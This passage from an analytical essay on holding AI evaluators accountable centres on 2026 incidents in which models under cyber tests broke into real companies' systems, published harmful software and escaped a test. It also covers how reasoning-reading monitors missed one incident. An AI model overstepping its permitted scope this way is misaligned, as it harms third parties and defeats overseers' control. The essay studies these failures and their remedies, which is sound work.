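| The model cannot do it | Users and researchers with better tools | Days to months | Abilities that nobody tries to bring out |
| The safeguards hold | Jailbreakers, reward hunters and other testers | Hours to months | Quiet misuse, and weak layers behind strong ones |
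| The model is aligned | The developer, from records of use, and outside researchers in part | Weeks to years, if ever | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Release adds little catastrophic risk | Nobody directly | Decades, if ever | Almost everything except its component claims |

Reputation should work best as a check on simple claims about what a released model can do. It works about as well for claims about safeguards when an outsider breaks them openly, but a criminal who breaks them has good reason to keep quiet. For claims about alignment, how well it works depends heavily on whether the developer compares test results with the model's behavior in real use and publishes the comparison.

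The earlier condition for careful work shows that reputation puts little pressure on evaluators when the risk is catastrophic. As in the laboratory example, suppose skimping saves 1, adds a 20 per cent chance of a false clearance and puts at risk a reputation worth 100. In the invented example, an attack has about a 13 per cent chance of happening within ten years. If it comes after five years, and the public blames the evaluator only in proportion to the 29 per cent chance that the model was responsible, the expected loss is about 0.4, which is less than the 1 saved by skimping.

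The public may instead blame the evaluator for every attack involving a cleared model. The expected loss would then rise to about 1.5, which would seem to justify careful work. But an evaluator that had tested properly would get the same blame, like the careful laboratory, so fear of blame would encourage refusing to clear models more than testing them well.

Evaluators can do better by putting their names to the smaller claims on which a verdict about catastrophe depends. Others can test a claim such as "Novices with this model do no better in the laboratory than novices with a search engine", as Hong and colleagues did. They can also test "Our experts could not break these safeguards in 40 hours", and an outsider who breaks them in two hours has good reason to publicize it.

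## The 2026 testing incidents: an evaluator's error that came to light

An error of conduct at Irregular, which evaluates what AI models can do in cyberattacks, became public in July 2026. The error had victims outside the test.

Irregular's exercises give a model a fictional scenario and ask it to break into another machine and find a piece of secret information. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but some of the test machines were connected, and a few models looked for their targets online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. In one incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, which Claude attacked. In another, Claude published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. In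 the third, Claude could not reach its intended target, so it broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

### Six months without an alarm

Anthropic at first dated the earliest incident to April, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident, from January. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of the four until late July. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the first announcement, and neither had detected anything. The public site's security system had removed the harmful software after about an hour, but apparently nobody traced it to an AI test.

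The errors came to light because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own past tests on 23 July and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them contained an attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports a rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says the problems usually arose late in a run, after hundreds of steps.

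Spot checks work badly against errors this rare. A random 1 per cent sample of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. With a 20 per cent sample, the rate of back-checks in Gujarat, the chance would have been about 74 per cent. The reader would also have had to recognise the problem among all the hacking that the test called for. Irregular points out that existing monitoring tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do in such a test. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also be misled by the model's mistakes. When Anthropic later tried out new monitors of this kind, they missed the incident with the harmful software because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation.

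Checking the test environment would have been much easier. The connection was open before any model misused it, so a technician who tried to reach an outside address from the test machine would probably have found the fault at once.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar accident that month and noticed it far sooner. It had deliberately given models internet access, and some of them took actions outside the exercise. According to OpenAI (2026), the test began on 25 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute knew there was internet traffic to watch, whereas Irregular and Anthropic believed there was none.

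Even Anthropic's review was incomplete. It had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which included the January incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Because of METR's request, the error came to light before METR had investigated anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other case as serious.

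Arthur Andersen's former clients went through something similar when one scandal made people look closely at accounts that nobody had questioned. If OpenAI's models had not attacked Hugging Face, the incidents at Irregular might still be unknown. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. The victims could have spoken up once Anthropic told them, but they too depended on Anthropic to look for the incidents. Other evaluators have checked their own past work. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

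### One vendor, four clients

Anthropic named Irregular in its first announcement, on 30 July, so the public could connect the error to a particular evaluator on the day it surfaced. The public did not learn how many developers the error had affected for another seven weeks. OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August, and Meta confirmed one the same week. The last case emerged on 19 September, when Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

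Journalists had asked Irregular whether there were more incidents. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that a spokesperson would not give further details while the investigation continued. Irregular has since said that it told the developers concerned in late July, so it presumably knew about Google's case when it declined to answer.

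Irregular says it timed its own account to follow its clients' public statements, out of respect for their processes. This is a normal courtesy in security work, and a tester that announced its clients' problems would soon lose them. But it also means the public doesn't learn the full extent of an evaluator's mistake until every client is ready to speak publicly.

The accounts of who told whom conflict. Anthropic says it found the incidents itself and notified Irregular on 27 July. Constantin writes that Irregular told all four developers in late July. OpenAI says it heard from Irregular on 29 July. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that Meta did too, and that Irregular credits Anthropic with discovering the problem. Most likely, Anthropic told Irregular, which then told the others. The order matters for Irregular's reputation because an evaluator that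 catches its own mistake deserves more trust than one whose client catches it.

The two companies also differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. They could both be partly right if several scenarios shared one wrong network setting, but Irregular doesn't quite say that. Another client would want to know which it was, because a fault in a shared setting would concern everyone who used the same machines, not only the developers whose models ran one scenario. Irregular writes mostly about the scenario with the real company's name and much less about the other incidents.

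### Sharing out the blame

The evaluator that ran the tests was known, but its share of the blame was still unclear. Anthropic attributed the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It listed steps both companies could have taken, such as testing the connection beforehand and watching the logs during the tests, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

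Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reports that Irregular admitted to an incorrect setting on its side but also pointed to the way its customers had set up their software. In November, according to Bloomberg, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the attacks on human error and time pressure and said that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended". He also said the fix was very simple and took less than a day.

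Developers were partly responsible for the time pressure. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and developers largely decide how long testers get with an unreleased model.

The models' behaviour also contributed to the incidents. In July Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Its researchers had replayed the harmful-software incident from various points, changing the evidence shown to the model, Claude Mythos 5. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the models' behaviour as reckless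 and their reasoning as biased towards continuing the task.

This is diffuse causation on a small scale. The attack probably would not have happened if Irregular had closed the connection, if Anthropic had checked it, or if the model had acted on the warning signs. After the Brumadinho dam collapse, TÜV SÜD and Vale could each blame the other. Irregular and Anthropic have each conceded some fault, and the transcripts record every step the models took, so an investigator has much better evidence than the judges in Munich have in the Brumadinho case.

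### What Irregular has lost so far

Irregular seems to have lost very little. OpenAI said in its announcement of the incident that it would continue the partnership. Anthropic thanked Irregular and said it looked forward to their joint work. Anthropic did pause all outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, which may have cost Irregular some business. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that these tests had resumed by 31 August, though Anthropic did not say which testers had returned. The outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November included results from Irregular, so OpenAI evidently still used the company.

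Investors do not appear to have been deterred either. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. A year later, two months after the scandal broke, Globes reported that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The round was not final, and whether it closed is not publicly known. Two estimates from August put the company's staff at about 35 and 45, and one from September put it at 50, but all three come from different sources, so they are weak evidence of hiring.

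Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder, told Globes that the publicity had done no damage. He said the company had deepened its work with the leading developers and that Google and OpenAI had become clients. He has an interest in saying so. Irregular had also worked on tests of OpenAI's models well before 2026, so it can hardly have first won OpenAI as a client after the scandal.

The incidents could still have hurt Irregular. Spending on AI security was rising fast, and the company might have been worth still more without the incidents. Contracts of this kind are private, so clients may have moved some work elsewhere without it becoming known. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts, but its first statement gave almost no detail and did not say what it would do about Irregular. Martin asked all the companies whether any victim was considering legal action and whether the police had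 been in touch, and got no answer.

One later decision looks like a penalty but isn't evidence of one. In November OpenAI chose four organisations for a new programme of outside assessments, and Irregular was not among them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will do:

| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
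| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models while they are in training |

None of these tasks is a test of hacking skill, which is Irregular's speciality, so its absence reveals nothing about OpenAI's opinion of it.

The penalty may have been so light for several reasons. Few companies can do this work, and a client that left Irregular might have got a tester that had never checked its own connections. The clients shared the mistake, so blaming Irregular publicly would have drawn attention to their own lack of monitoring. Much of the public alarm was also about the models. Constantin observes that four developers losing control of four models is a story about what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a story about managing a supplier.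 Globes even suggests that the reports created buzz around the company.

If clients withdraw almost no business, an evaluator has little reason to be careful, even when its errors surface quickly and are clearly traced to it. Irregular might lose far more business after a second error, just as the Japanese auditor ChuoAoyama survived its suspension but not the next scandal.

A light penalty can also make testers more open after an error. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review and told other clients within days. A company that expected the error to ruin it would have had reason to delay, or to keep fewer logs. Anthropic calls its approach a "blameless postmortem", a practice in which people describe their mistakes fully because nobody will punish them for it. But a light penalty also gives testers less reason to prevent errors in the first place.

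### A missed danger that came out by accident

Irregular's error was unusually easy to establish once somebody looked, because it left transcripts, damaged systems and victims with a reason to find out what had happened. If Irregular had instead sealed its machines properly but set exercises that were too easy, it could have concluded that a model was worse at hacking than it really was. Anthropic could then have searched all 141,006 transcripts for attacks on outsiders and found none. The search would not have revealed the dangerous abilities that the exercises failed to test.

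The incidents did expose one missed danger, though it was mainly Anthropic's. The company admits that its own checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise in which some signs pointed to a simulation, others pointed to the real world, and the task had no solution within its permitted limits. Irregular's environment had created such conditions by mistake. When Anthropic rebuilt them on purpose, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. (Anthropic is cautious about these figures, because the rebuilt exercise really is a simulation and the models may recognise that.)

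If Irregular had closed the connection, nobody would have been hurt, and this fault in Mythos 5 might well have gone unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic says it has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests, and that other gaps probably remain.

### Which remedies help with which link

The incidents led to new practices and strengthened the case for older proposals. Most of these would help people learn of an error or trace it, but few would help equally with both.

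| Remedy | Would more errors surface? | Would they be easier to trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection checks and live monitoring | Yes, for errors of conduct | A little |
| Dated run records and a right to retrospective review | Yes, at least to clients | Yes |
| METR's investigation of the incidents | Yes | Yes, at least on Anthropic's side |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, mainly for developers' errors | In part |
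| Compulsory audits | Only if somebody rechecks them | Only if the auditor's name and work are on record |
| A register of auditors | Not by itself | Yes, once an error is known |
| White House accord | Not directly | Not directly |

Anthropic's changes are the most immediate. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. Testers should also tell the model exactly which targets are allowed, check that the exercise can be solved, and run a monitor that stops the test and alerts a person if the model strays. These steps should catch another open connection within hours, but they would do little about exercises that are too easy. A written list of permitted targets would also make it easier to decide afterwards whether the tester or the model was at fault.

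A commentary in SC Media, a publication for security professionals, proposes that evaluators keep something closer to an audit file, with a dated record for each run of the test environment's version and network rules, the permitted targets, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. If a fault were later found in the environment, even through another client's test, the evaluator would have to tell every client whose runs had used it. A client could also ask to have its past runs checked against the faulty settings.

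Such records could have shown on 27 July whether the fault lay in one scenario or several, and which developers it affected. They would also weaken the defence that TÜV SÜD used about the dam, because a dated record shows what the evaluator examined. But the proposal concerns contracts between evaluators and clients, so the public would gain only if the contract or the law required somebody to publish the result. Unlike old certificates, old transcripts also let researchers search years later for a danger that nobody had thought of at the time, although they will find only behaviour that the test prompted.

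METR's investigation is a retrospective review of this kind. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The investigation could settle much of the disagreement about what the models understood. As Anthropic describes it, the agreement concerns Anthropic's own files and staff, so METR may learn less about what went wrong inside Irregular. No findings appear to be public yet. METR published a report on Anthropic in early November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* distinguishes it from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

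### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with much the same access as an employee. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that METR would be the first. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

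The right to publish matters as much as the access. Anthropic's outside reviewers have worked under several different terms:

| Reviewer | Can Anthropic stop publication? |
|---|---|
| SecureBio and others doing narrow reviews | Yes, they need its permission |
| METR, in a review published on 20 October | Yes, and it could also remove any passage |
| METR, in a review published on 5 November | It could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
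| METR's embedded team | No, but it can have certain narrow kinds of information removed |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* is the source for the first and last rows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing from the October review and that its comments led only to minor changes. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto makes it hard to judge reviews in general, because readers see only those that the company allowed, and a vetoed review might leave no trace.

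METR had more freedom in its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider without internal data could hardly have raised that doubt. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of how fast the company's progress was speeding up, but readers at least knew that something was missing.

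Embedding should therefore expose more of a developer's mistakes, including some that can be found only in internal records. It could also help the evaluator see whether the training team, the safety team or an outside tester caused a problem. It does much less to expose the embedded evaluator's own mistakes, because outsiders cannot repeat work that depends on confidential files, and the developer may be the only one who knows when the evaluator has missed something.

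A second team with the same access could check the first team's findings. OpenAI's programme does this to a small extent, since both Apollo Research and METR will examine whether its safeguards or monitoring catch misbehaviour. But if two developers rely heavily on METR, a weakness in its methods could affect its verdicts on both.

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they give it computing credits and access, which is more valuable than the credits. Anthropic compares embedding to the way bank regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whom a bank cannot remove, METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

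### Laws, a register and an accord

A law can remove this dependence on invitations by requiring audits of AI developers, as Illinois's SB 315 does. But requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that anyone will discover a bad one. Listed American companies must have their accounts audited, yet Dyck and colleagues estimate that most serious misreporting stays hidden. An audit law would bring more errors to light if the state or an independent body rechecked a random sample of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Requiring auditors to file their names, methods and records would make errors easier to trace. If the developer chooses and pays an auditor who files only a short opinion, the law may mostly increase the number of opinions without exposing many more errors.

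A register of AI auditors, the subject of California's AB 1405, can help with attribution by showing who is in the trade and who carried out a particular audit. As with the naming of audit partners in America, though, knowing the name is of little use until outsiders know that an audit went wrong. A register would be more useful if it also recorded confirmed errors. With such a register, a developer considering hiring Irregular in August could have looked up information that the company would not give journalists.

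Freedman and Hadfield favour the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress that would license independent organisations to verify whether developers' safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Licensing would mainly strengthen the last link, because a regulator could suspend an organisation's licence even when its clients did not want to leave. But the regulator could act only on errors it knew about, so licensing would still need some form of rechecking.

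The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these measures on paper. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it voluntarily and promised, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That promise alone does not reveal mistaken verdicts or identify the evaluators responsible for them. The accord may still have had some effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned it when they announced their new evaluators, which each company had chosen itself.
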